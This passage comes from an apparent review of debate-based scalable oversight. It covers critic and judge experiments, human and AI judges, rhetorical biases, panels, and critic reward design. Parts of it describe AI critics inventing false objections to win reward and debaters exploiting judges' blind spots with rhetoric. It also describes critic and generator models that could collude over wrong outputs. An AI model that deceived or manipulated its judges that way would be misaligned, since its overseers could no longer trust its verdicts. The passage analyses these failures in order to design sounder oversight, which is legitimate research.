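| Qwen3.5 122B / 35B, programming | 61% → 33% | 5% → 5% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash, puzzles | 49% → 22% | 1% → 0% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5, puzzles | 70% → 47% | 4% → 1% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B / 20B, programming | 42% → 42% | 7% → 5% | 82% → 31% |
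| Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B, programming | 38% → 43% | 16% → 12% | 67% → 53% |

J rises by 0.26 to 0.28 in the first three rows. This is a substantial improvement, but the Opus judge still accepted almost half of the wrong answers after a debate.

The effect of a critique on Opus 4.5 depends on the baseline. When Opus was given only the answers, it rejected about a third of the correct ones. Adding a critique raised its acceptance of correct answers by 33 points and of wrong answers by about 9. For the larger Qwen judge, adding a critique cut its acceptance of wrong answers by 35 points and barely changed its acceptance of correct ones.

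Critics also raised false objections to under 2% of all puzzle answers and between 3% and 11% of programming answers. In one case, the critic traced a correct program but skipped a step that updated a counter, and concluded that the program failed. When the generator pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a made-up rule for a puzzle is easy to test against the worked examples, while a faulty trace of a program looks plausible to a judge that can't run it.

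The same group had found the opposite effect in an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks. Debate appeared to raise the false acceptance rate from 30%, when the judge saw only the answer, to 90%. The group attributed this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions, and an AI-led audit flagged problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks. This is a reasonable explanation, since a judge can't be scored fairly against a wrong answer key. However, the group settled on its current tasks after an unfavourable result elsewhere.

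### Whether the judge checks or defers

The evidence for the condition on the critic's ability is fairly good. Every debater was better at checking answers than at producing them, even in the pairings where debate didn't help. In the May paper, the critic's advantage over the judge separated the pairings where debate helped from those where it didn't. For gpt-oss, the critic was slightly worse at classifying answers than the judge that saw only the answer, and for the smaller Qwen pairing the critic was 0.7 points better.

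Changing the judge had the effect expected from this condition. Elasky and colleagues kept the larger Qwen pairing's programming transcripts but replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model that had written the critiques. Macro-F1 for the answer alone rose from 0.661 to 0.801, while the score for full debate barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14 points to 3. The critique had apparently given the weaker judge roughly what a stronger judge could work out without it.

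The results also depended on the judge's instructions, which originally told it to distrust the generator's defence and verify the program independently. With simpler instructions, the 35B judge did better in consultancy, which halved debate's advantage to about 7 points. Telling the judge to verify programs independently may have encouraged it to invent faults. In one case, both debaters agreed that a program was correct, but the judge rejected it over a bug that the code explicitly guarded against. But simpler instructions lowered most of the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because more of its verdicts were in an unreadable format.

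It is less clear whether judges verify critics' claims. The table's figures for checking come from a Claude Opus model that labelled samples of transcripts, and nobody has compared its labels with a human reader's. The gpt-oss figure fell from 82% to 31%, too large a drop to be sampling error, and its transcripts include some striking failures. In one, the generator's program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right answer was 1. The critic identified that input but misstated what the program would print. The judge accepted the program with 99% confidence, citing a special case for zero that the program did not contain.

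However, a judge can write out a check of the critic's view without reaching an independent conclusion. The judges that appeared to check their critics also did badly when the critic was wrong. The larger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how often it ruled correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's view, despite instructions to verify it. Some of the drop would have happened even without rubber stamping, because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems.

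These pairings can't show which condition matters more, because neither held for gpt-oss or the smaller Qwen models in programming. The critic and judge also came from the same model family each time, so they may have shared blind spots that a critic from another family would have exposed.

Michael also objected that a critic free to agree is closer to a "scaffolded grader" than to an opponent. Elasky and colleagues accept that their debate isn't adversarial. Their critic had no incentive to mislead, so a judge that deferred to it could still do well. The same judge might do much worse against a critic rewarded for every rejection.

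### One critique or several rounds

In the three pairings that benefited in the May paper, rebuttals rarely changed the verdict, which was the same after a full debate as after a single critique in 94 to 99% of cases. For the smaller Qwen pairing, rebuttals turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections but did not improve accuracy. With the larger Qwen models, a full debate used about 60,000 tokens per programming problem, roughly twice as many as a single critique.

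Extra text and computation alone don't explain the benefit of the critique. Elasky and colleagues had a second consultant write and defend its own answer to the same programming problem. Compared with having one consultant, the larger Qwen judge did no better and the 4B judge did worse.

The 2024 experiments also found little benefit from longer debates, but their tasks may be too simple to need rebuttals. A competition program often fails on a single input that the critic can name at once, so there is no large dispute to narrow down. Rebuttals may also be useful in training even if they don't change individual verdicts.

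### Measuring the advantage of honesty

Judge accuracy can be a poor guide to which protocol to train with. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever the model answers. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was allowed to choose which answer to defend on school mathematics problems in the paper's experiments, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. The OpenTrust judge would therefore be more than 90% accurate, but its verdicts would be useless for training because they would reward wrong answers as much as right ones.

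Kenton and colleagues found something similar when consultants defended the answer they would have given anyway. On the reading tasks, the consultants chose the correct answer 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate with a consultant than with a debate. But judges found consultants about as convincing when they were wrong as when they were right. When the model had an opponent, judges were somewhat less accurate if its answer was correct and much more accurate if it was wrong.

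Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much a protocol rewards an agent for arguing for the truth:

agent score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability that the judge gives the correct answer after an agent has argued for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after an agent has argued for it. The two need not add up to one, because they usually come from separate conversations. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the score is zero.

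The measure is closely related to J, which would be 0.2 in this example if the judge accepted answers with those probabilities. Because of the logarithm, the score depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so 0.02 and 0.015 also give 0.29. If the reward is the judge's probability itself, honesty then raises it by only 0.005, so J is the better guide to the strength of the training signal.

In a small experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used 100 school mathematics problems, a GPT-4o-mini judge and stronger models as agents, some with a calculator. They scored the results with a squared-error version of the measure, which has a maximum of 2:

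| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge without help | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate's lead over the unaided judge is small for an experiment of this size. Consultancy did far worse than a single argument. The researchers attribute this to the judge's questions, which gave the consultant more chances to manipulate it. But the consultants also had different instructions, under which persuading the judge was their only goal, so the questions may not fully explain the result.

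The score also depends on how well current models can imitate honest and dishonest agents when prompted. Training might produce more persuasive wrong answers than prompting does. An average can also hide a few questions on which lying is rewarded more than honesty, and training would teach the generator to give the wrong answer to those. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest examining the worst cases as well.

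## Human judges: prior beliefs, biases and panels

Most judges in the experiments so far have been AI models. Irving and colleagues wanted the judge to be a person, and people often have an opinion on the question before the debate begins. Debate helps such judges only if it corrects their mistaken opinions more often than it undermines their correct ones.

### From hidden texts to existing opinions

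Parrish and colleagues ran some of the earliest tests with people in 2022. Their debates lasted one or two turns and did not help people answer hard reading questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that human judges decided more accurately after a debate than after consultancy. The debaters, who were people standing in for AI systems, could see a text that was hidden from the judge. The longer-term plan, according to the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, was for a human judge to moderate a debate between two AIs. Khan and colleagues ran debates of this kind in 2024, again with a hidden text, and judges were again more accurate after debate than after consultancy.

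A judge who has never seen the story has no opinion about it to correct, so Rahman, Issaka and colleagues used claims about COVID-19 and climate change in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). They sorted their judges into people with mainstream views and sceptics, and found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy. AI judges instructed to play a human persona did better than both the people and the AI judges without a persona. Most people had already heard a great deal about these subjects, especially the pandemic, so a study of weaker opinions would need subjects that few people know much about.

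### Correct and mistaken prior beliefs

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten such subjects, including supersonic aircraft, mirror-image molecules and exascale computers. For each subject, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair.

Each participant first chose between two general claims, such as whether reliable supersonic aircraft exist. This choice divided participants roughly equally into those with correct prior beliefs and those with mistaken ones. They then chose between two specific statements. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and gave up. After stating their confidence, participants read a three-round debate between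 two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In consultancy, they instead questioned a single copy that defended an assigned statement.

The October 2026 paper reports 507 judgments, one per person, but the group sizes in its results add up to 493. The p-values below are adjusted for the number of tests, and values under 0.05 count as significant.

| What people saw | People | Right before | Right after | Adjusted p |
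|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a different question on the same subject | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |

In the first group, 19 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and four switched the other way. The gain was 16 points, with a simple 95% interval of about 7 to 26 points.

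That gain is probably an overestimate. The groups in the third and fourth rows had followed the same procedure up to this stage, because their discussions came later, and they gained 11 and 4 points. Pooling the three groups gives a gain of about 10 points, with an interval from 5 to 16, and a final accuracy of 59%. Debate seems to have helped, but people were still only moderately more accurate than a coin toss.

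In the first group, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people with a mistaken prior belief and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those with a correct one. The first gain is larger partly because those people had more wrong answers to correct, and neither gain is significant by itself. After the debate, people who began with a mistaken general belief still chose the false statement more often than the true one.

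Debate seems to have done better than consultancy mainly because the presence of an opponent protected correct opinions. Across the three pooled groups, debate corrected 35% of the people who had started with the wrong statement. Consultancy did no worse, correcting 41%, because half of the consultants were arguing for the truth. But 44% of the people who had started with the right statement abandoned it after consultancy, compared with 16% after debate.

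Consultancy also raised people's average confidence the most, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while their accuracy slipped. Debate raised it from 58 to 68. Confidence was still somewhat informative in the debate groups. Keeping only the verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 raised accuracy from 61% to 75%, but discarded nearly three quarters of the verdicts.

Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit of a debate carries over to related questions, because the second group ended up about as accurate as the first. This evidence is weak because the interval for the second group's final accuracy, 49% to 67%, includes chance accuracy, and the true difference between the two groups could be 13 points or more in either direction.

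The answer key may also contain some errors, since no experts checked the statements. For example, it marks as true the statement that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, but whether this is true depends on what counts as an organ. The questions also test factual knowledge, whereas judging a long proof or a research plan requires following many steps of reasoning. These debates of at most 600 words provide little evidence about that kind of judging.

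### AI judges on the same debates

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges. The table shows the results for judges that were not told what to believe.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
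| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

GPT-5.2 gained between five and six points in accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 lost about six points after debate, just short of significance, and nearly eight after consultancy (p = 0.041). Two other small open models, from the Llama and Qwen families, also became less accurate after debate, though not significantly.

People benefited more from debate than the AI judges did, but every AI judge in the table except Gemma was still right more often than people after a debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which fits the results with hidden texts. Most of the facts were probably in the larger models' training data, so the debates gave these models little new information, and they are a poor test of weak judges. Gemma is a better test, and after the debates it did no better than guessing.

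To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also instructed AI judges to hold a correct or mistaken general belief. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 moved slightly further towards the belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a correct belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a mistaken one. These changes nearly cancelled out, leaving its overall accuracy at 51%. With a mistaken belief, GPT-5.2 also fell, from 17% to 6%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%, which helped to raise its overall accuracy by ten points (p < 0.001).

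These figures are hard to interpret as changes of mind. The model had instructions to answer from its assigned point of view and also to revise that view if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that kept the mistaken belief may have given more weight to the first instruction.

### Rhetoric that moves the verdict

Debaters in Carro and colleagues' study argued as well as they could within a word limit. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues deliberately gave one side a rhetorical advantage in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, also published in October 2026. Their debates concern four short detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accuses the culprit, and the other accuses the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had found most suspicious. The debaters may interpret the story's facts but not invent any, and the judge sees only the debate.

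The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use one of four strategies:

- anchoring, which presents the side's opening facts as the frame for everything that follows
- verbosity, which uses more words and supporting detail than the argument needs
- jargon, which uses legal or forensic terms that add nothing to the reasoning
- fallacies, such as a hasty generalisation or a false choice between two options

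Each strategy appeared in the true side's speeches in some debates and in the false side's speeches in others, while the opponent's speeches were left unchanged. There were 68 debates in total, including four unaltered ones for comparison. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

Overall, the strategies moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). Estimates for single strategies range from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None of these is significant, and the study was too small to rank them.

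The 8.6 points are half the difference between two groups. When the first speaker used a strategy, 67% of people chose the first speaker's side, and when the second speaker used one, 50% did. In the unaltered debates, 71% chose the first speaker's side. Compared with those debates, the strategies helped the second speaker a great deal and the first speaker not at all. Only 72 people judged the unaltered debates, so this pattern may be partly due to chance.

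The researchers kept a rewritten speech only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and moved none the other way. Because the speeches had already swayed at least one AI judge, the result is a poor estimate of how much an average piece of jargon sways people. But the selection reasonably imitates training, which also keeps the arguments that work.

People rarely noticed the alterations. After giving their verdicts, 55% reported some bias in the altered debates, and 49% reported it in the unaltered ones. The 88 people who correctly named the side using a strategy had chosen that side less often than the others had (48% against 63%). Recognising the strategy may have protected them from it, but they were asked about bias only after the verdict, so they may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. These 88 people were also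 no more accurate than the rest.

### Differences between the stories

Accuracy varied more between the stories than between the strategies. Among the 242 participants whose written explanations the researchers analysed, the share who found the culprit was 72% for *Our Quarterback Is Missing*, 66% for *The Diamond Necklace*, 51% for *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* and 29% for *The Missing Briefcase*. The last figure is well below chance, so most people were making the same mistake on that story.

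*The Diamond Necklace* shows how this can happen. The thief is a guest whose pointed heels leave marks in the carpet, and the false side accuses a colonel with large coat pockets. Of the people who relied on physical evidence, 85% (29 of 34) chose correctly, compared with 25% (4 of 16) of the rest, many of whom reasoned that the colonel could have hidden the necklace in his pockets. Directing judges towards physical evidence might therefore help in this story. In *Our Quarterback Is Missing*, however, people who cited physical evidence performed slightly worse than those who did not.

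Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues also report that people were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They interpret this as an effect of speaking order, but the order was fixed within each of the four stories, and the true side spoke first in the two that people found easiest. Speaking first may well be an advantage, but with only these four stories, its effect can't be separated from the difficulty of the cases.

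### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies measure different things, although their titles suggest opposite conclusions. Carro and colleagues compared each person's opinion before and after a debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues compared verdicts on two versions of a debate. They did not ask for an opinion beforehand and had no group without a debate, so their results can't show whether debate helps or harms accuracy.

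Both findings can be true, because a debate can give people useful information and still leave them open to rhetoric. If only the false side used the strategies, and they worked as well on Carro and colleagues' questions, an 8.6-point shift would cancel most of the pooled 10-point gain. If both sides used them, much of their effect might cancel out. Neither study tested this. In the second study, the researchers prescribed the strategies, so it doesn't show how often a model would learn them in training.

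The studies differ on how accurate confident people are. The most confident people in Carro and colleagues' debate groups were correct about three quarters of the time. In the detective study, people who gave one of the top two confidence ratings were correct less than half the time, and more confident people were slightly more likely to have chosen the side using a strategy. The material may explain the difference. Some people are confident because they know a fact about supersonic aircraft, but nobody has outside knowledge of a fictional theft. Developers who plan to rely on confident verdicts should first use questions with known answers to check that confidence tracks accuracy on their task.

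### When a panel helps

One common response to unreliable judges is to use several of them. The mathematics goes back to the eighteenth century and the Marquis de Condorcet. If each of three judges is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

If each judge independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority vote is right about 65% of the time with three judges and about 71% with seven. If each has a 40% chance, the figures are 35% and 29%, so adding judges makes the verdict worse.

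Real judges share some of their errors, so a majority vote can be less accurate than the average judge even when that average is above 50%. Suppose that half of the questions are easy, with each judge right 90% of the time, and half are misleading, with each judge right 30% of the time. The average judge is right 60% of the time. A panel of three is right on 97% of the easy questions and 22% of the misleading ones, or 59% overall, and a panel of seven is right on only 56%. In the detective study, majorities of three independent judges would raise accuracy from 72% to about 81% on the easiest story and lower it from 29% to about 20% on the hardest.

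A panel is therefore most useful when different questions mislead different judges. Asking one judge repeatedly removes only random errors, while a panel can also outvote one member's consistent error if most other members don't share it.

In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (June 2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue on theoretical grounds that a judge's consistent errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. In a talk on the same problem, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris describes debaters steering the argument towards the judge's blind spots. A debater facing jurors with different blind spots has to find a point that misleads most of them at once, but Voudouris warns that a jury can amplify the error if its members share a blind spot. The June paper leaves open how to use jurors' confidence, how diverse jurors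 need to be, whether they should discuss the case and whether people and AI models should serve together.

### Votes and discussions among people

Carro and colleagues' study offers some early evidence on all four. To test voting, they took people who had judged the same debate separately and afterwards put them into 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. With each vote weighted by the person's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains are significant (p = 0.028), and the paper describes weighted voting as the most accurate protocol for people.

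These gains of 19 points combine the effects of debate and voting. In the three experiments that supplied the voters, about 59% of individual verdicts were right after the debate. By Condorcet's formula, majorities of three should then be right about 63% of the time, which is almost exactly the observed rate. Voting therefore seems to have added about four points to the accuracy of a single person, but a sample of 72 groups is too small to confirm this. Weighted voting was right in two more of the 72 groups than ordinary voting.

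Before the debate, majority voting appears to have lowered accuracy, from about 48% for individual verdicts to 43.1% for majorities. The formula predicts a change in this direction when the average judge is slightly below chance. A developer should therefore be confident that a debate has lifted the judges above chance before relying on their majority.

Discussion did not make people's verdicts more accurate. After reading a debate and giving a verdict, 127 participants talked in small groups for three to ten minutes while a neutral researcher kept the conversation going. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Six people switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it, yet average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Another 105 people each talked with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

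### Panels of AI judges

The AI panels show more clearly how discussion can go wrong. Carro and colleagues built panels from three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and told each copy to hold a correct or a mistaken belief. In half of the panels, the mistaken copies outnumbered the correct ones by one. The overall accuracy near 50% therefore results mostly from this design, and the changes during discussion are more informative.

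In panels of three, a copy in the minority after the debate changed its answer during the discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for a copy in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the rates were 54% and 5%. Panels that had to agree became less accurate, falling from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). Most of the drop occurred in panels whose majority had been told the truth, where accuracy fell from 93% to 82%. Panels that voted without discussion ended at 53.8% accuracy.

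Outnumbered copies abandoned correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, even though the copies with the correct answer had reported slightly more confidence. They abandoned correct answers 26% of the time and switched from wrong answers to correct ones 18% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 17% and 9%. Laddha and colleagues had similarly seen copies of a smaller model give up correct verdicts under criticism.

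Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong answers may have been more persuasive, which would count against the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A less worrying explanation they offer is that copies told to hold a mistaken belief may have held it more firmly. There is strong evidence of pressure from the majority, but weaker evidence that it affects correct copies more, since one comparison that accounted for confidence was not significant (p = 0.22).

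The results were different when the researchers drew the seven judges from five different models and gave each a demographic persona. In these mixed panels, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). Outnumbered judges corrected a wrong answer 28% of the time and abandoned a correct one only 11% of the time. This supports the theoretical case for diverse juries, but the researchers introduced the different models and the personas together, so either could be responsible. The researchers also didn't test voting in mixed panels, so it is unclear whether discussion is worth the extra computation there.

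Going from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy in any of their protocols. *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a study of AI panels that look for errors in written reasoning, also found that three jurors did about as well as larger panels, and that performance dropped most sharply at two. Even a well-chosen panel may be barely better than a strong single judge. Laddha and colleagues tried all ten possible panels of three from their five best judges, and the best panel beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points.

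All these experiments measured average accuracy on questions the researchers chose. Voudouris and his co-authors are more concerned with the worst case, because a debater trained to win can look for claims that a jury gets wrong. A panel that is right 65% of the time on average may still be wrong nearly every time on some kinds of claim. Carro and colleagues' debaters could not look for such claims because they had to defend the statements they were given.

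## What noisy verdicts reward in the critic

A critic can choose its objections, and training reinforces the ones that persuade the judge. Because the critic earns 1 − r, where r is the generator's reward, these include objections that persuade the judge to reject a correct output.

### Objecting to everything

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a fifth of the generator's outputs are wrong and the judge rejects outputs at these rates:

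| | After an objection | Without an objection |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 80% | 40% |
| Correct outputs | 30% | 10% |

This judge is fairly good, since it dismisses most false objections. Even so, a critic that objects to everything earns more than one that objects only to real faults:

- objecting to everything: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40
- objecting only to real faults: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24

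Both critics earn 0.16 from wrong outputs. The first earns another 0.24 from correct outputs that the judge wrongly rejects, so 60% of its wins come from judge errors.

That share grows as the generator improves. If only a twentieth of outputs are wrong, the critic that objects to everything gets a reward of 0.325, and 88% of that comes from judge errors. A critic that never objects would also gain less by starting to object to real faults, 0.02 instead of the 0.08 it would gain if a fifth of outputs were wrong. Objecting to the correct outputs too would add a further 0.19, compared with 0.16 if a fifth were wrong.

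The share of outputs that are wrong also affects which skills the critic is rewarded for improving. When a fifth are wrong, making its false objections slightly more convincing raises its reward four times as much as making its true ones more convincing by the same amount, because it sees four times as many correct outputs as wrong ones. When a twentieth are wrong, the difference is 19 times.

Under this reward, the critic benefits from staying silent only if an objection would backfire, for example because a clumsy one makes the judge trust the solution more. Telling the critic to be fair doesn't change that. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic instructed to confirm correct solutions often conceded early in training but rarely later.

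### What the generator gets from a dishonest critic

In the same example, the signal gap J depends on the critic:

| | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | J | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 90% | 60% | 0.3 | 80% |
| Critic that objects only to real faults | 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 88% |
| Critic that objects to everything | 70% | 20% | 0.5 | 72% |

The critic that objects to everything makes the judge less accurate but raises J from 0.3 to 0.5, because its objections increase rejections of wrong outputs by 40 points and rejections of correct ones by only 20. A dishonest critic can therefore improve the generator's training signal. The ranking of the three setups stays the same if rewards are divided by their standard deviation, as in GRPO. The standardised difference between correct and wrong outputs is about 1.6 with the honest critic, 1.0 with the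 dishonest one and 0.8 without a critic.

This supports Brown-Cohen and Kenton's view that a critic that lies doesn't necessarily ruin training, but it depends on the judge responding more strongly to true objections than to false ones. The critic's reward keeps rising as it gets more correct outputs rejected, even though the generator learns less. If the critic gets 50% of correct outputs rejected instead of 30%, J falls back to 0.3, its value without a critic. Beyond 50%, the generator would learn faster without a critic, and at 80% it would learn nothing.

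The example also treats all correct outputs alike. If false objections work mainly against short solutions, the generator will learn to write long ones, whatever the average J is. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) raise this possibility for human judges in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Critics can remove some human biases but may introduce new ones, and consistent biases in the labels could make the trained model worse.

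### Invented and trivial faults

Critics made false objections before anyone trained them to win debates. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models at OpenAI to criticise summaries by imitating human-written critiques. The format required the critic to name a fault even in a perfect summary, although a separate score estimated whether there was anything to criticise.

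People who saw the model's suggestions wrote about 50% more critiques than people working alone. The researchers had people write some summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, then asked those writers whether the critiques were valid. The writers judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid and 73% of the unassisted ones. Assistance therefore hardly changed the proportion of bad critiques, but people with assistance found the deliberate flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people without it.

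Some of the extra critiques were trivial, however, and people rated summaries lower when they had help. Saunders and colleagues could not fully separate better judgment from undue influence. They warn that a misleading critique of a good output may look the same as a good critique of a poor one.

McAleese and colleagues trained a critic on code instead of summaries, using reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and recorded each bug. They then compared and rated critiques of the altered programs, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict those ratings. The resulting critic, CriticGPT, caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors reviewing the code themselves. It also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, although less often than ChatGPT without this training.

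Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include a real bug, and also more likely to include a false or trivial one. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced fewer spurious claims than the model alone and caught a similar number of bugs. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance between catching bugs and avoiding spurious claims by searching among 28 candidate critiques with a larger or smaller bonus for each additional claim. They did not know which balance would produce the best generator, because finding out would have required a separate training run for each setting.

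### Paying for the right verdict

The most direct change is to reward the critic when the judge's verdict is right, which requires tasks with known answers. In the example, a critic that objects only to real faults then earns the most, 0.88, compared with 0.80 for one that never objects and 0.72 for one that objects to everything.

The incentive to look for faults is still weak when faults are rare. If 5% of outputs are wrong, the honest critic earns 0.895 and the silent one 0.875, so a critic loses little by approving everything. Developers can correct this by including more wrong outputs in the training examples. If half are wrong, the honest critic earns 0.85 and the silent one 0.65. Inserting bugs has a similar effect because it guarantees that there is something to find. McAleese and colleagues found that critics did much worse when trained only on unaltered code, probably because contractors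 agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to refer to.

Another option is to reward the critic based on how another model's answers change when it revises them. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that this alone did not produce good critics on school mathematics problems. Some critics became too conservative and encouraged the other model to keep its answers, right or wrong. Others became too aggressive, so the model corrected more wrong answers but risked changing more right answers to wrong ones.

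*ReCrit* (2026) tries to balance the two by giving a different reward for each possible change:

| First answer | Answer after the critique | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |

Fixing a wrong answer earns 1.1 more reward than leaving it wrong, and keeping a right answer earns 1.6 more than spoiling it. If an objection is as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, objecting raises the expected reward only when the chance that the first answer is wrong exceeds 59% (1.6 / 2.7). With a simple reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, the threshold would be 50%. The penalty for leaving an answer wrong is deliberately small because the model may be unable to solve the problem, and a large penalty could teach it to change answers blindly.

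A reward that depends on the judge's verdict also contains the judge's noise. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic could learn to classify solutions correctly from known answers but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth. In a September 2026 experiment by Brown, Kirch and colleagues, a critic trained to stop deferring to false answers improved more slowly when the judge penalised deference less reliably.

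If the answers are known, developers could also train the generator on them directly, without a critic. The reason to train a critic anyway would be that it might stay honest when it moves from competition problems to research plans. That is plausible, but the example suggests the honesty wouldn't last if developers went back to rewarding the critic with 1 − r.

### Paying the critic to concede

Elasky and colleagues' critic was free to agree with the generator and had no reward to lose by doing so. A critic whose reward is 1 − r can lose reward by agreeing. On a correct output in the example, it gets 0.1 for conceding and 0.3 for objecting, so it needs a reward above 0.3 for conceding as well as permission to concede.

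Suppose the critic earns a fixed amount d for conceding, and the two rewards must still add up to one. The generator then gets 1 − d for a correct output, which is less than 0.7, and still gets 0.2 for a wrong output after an objection, so the difference is less than 0.5. Even if the critic never makes another false objection, the generator's training signal is slightly worse than with a critic that objects to everything, because the critic's reward for honest concessions is taken from the generator's reward for correct answers. With an even split, d = 0.5, the difference is 0.3, the same as without a critic.

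Kenton and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, training that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic. If those draws split the reward, this arithmetic may partly explain the result.

The alternative is to reward the critic separately for conceding and still base the generator's reward on the judge's verdict. With an honest critic, J is then 0.7. But the rewards no longer add up to one, so the two models may gain by cooperating. When the critic objects to a wrong output, they earn a total of 1. When it concedes, the generator earns 0.6 on average and the critic earns d, so their total exceeds 1 if d is above 0.4. A concession reward between 0.3 and 0.4 therefore discourages false objections without encouraging collusion over wrong outputs. This range disappears once the critic can get more than 40% of correct outputs rejected.

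### Fining false objections

Developers could also leave the basic reward alone and subtract a penalty F whenever a detector flags an objection as false. The detector will make mistakes too. Let h be the chance that it flags a false objection and f the chance that it flags a true one.

A false objection raises the critic's reward by 0.2 on average, from 0.1 to 0.3, and costs it hF. A true objection raises the reward by 0.4, from 0.4 to 0.8, and costs fF. The fine deters false objections and leaves true ones worthwhile if

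0.2 / h < F < 0.4 / f

The range depends on both the detector and the judge:

| Correct outputs rejected after an objection | False objections flagged (h) | True objections flagged (f) | Fines that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 0% | above 0.20 |
| 30% | 80% | 20% | 0.25 to 2.00 |
| 30% | 50% | 50% | 0.40 to 0.80 |
| 70% | 80% | 20% | 0.75 to 2.00 |
| 70% | 50% | 50% | none |

The fine in the third row works even though the detector is no better than a coin toss. The judge already favours true objections, so penalising all objections equally is enough to make the false ones unprofitable. A flat fine of 0.3 with no detector would do the same. Once the critic has learned to get 70% of correct outputs rejected, a false objection gains it 0.6 and a true one only 0.4, so any flat fine high enough to stop the false ones also stops the true ones. The detector then has to flag false objections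 more often than true ones. In general, a suitable fine exists only if h/f is greater than the gain from a false objection divided by the gain from a true one.

A fine that works at the start of training may also stop working later. With the detector in the second row, a fine of 0.5 is well within the range at first but too low by the fourth row. If the critic learns to disguise false objections so that the detector flags only 30% of them, the fine has to exceed 0.67 even with the original judge.

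### How sure the critic should be

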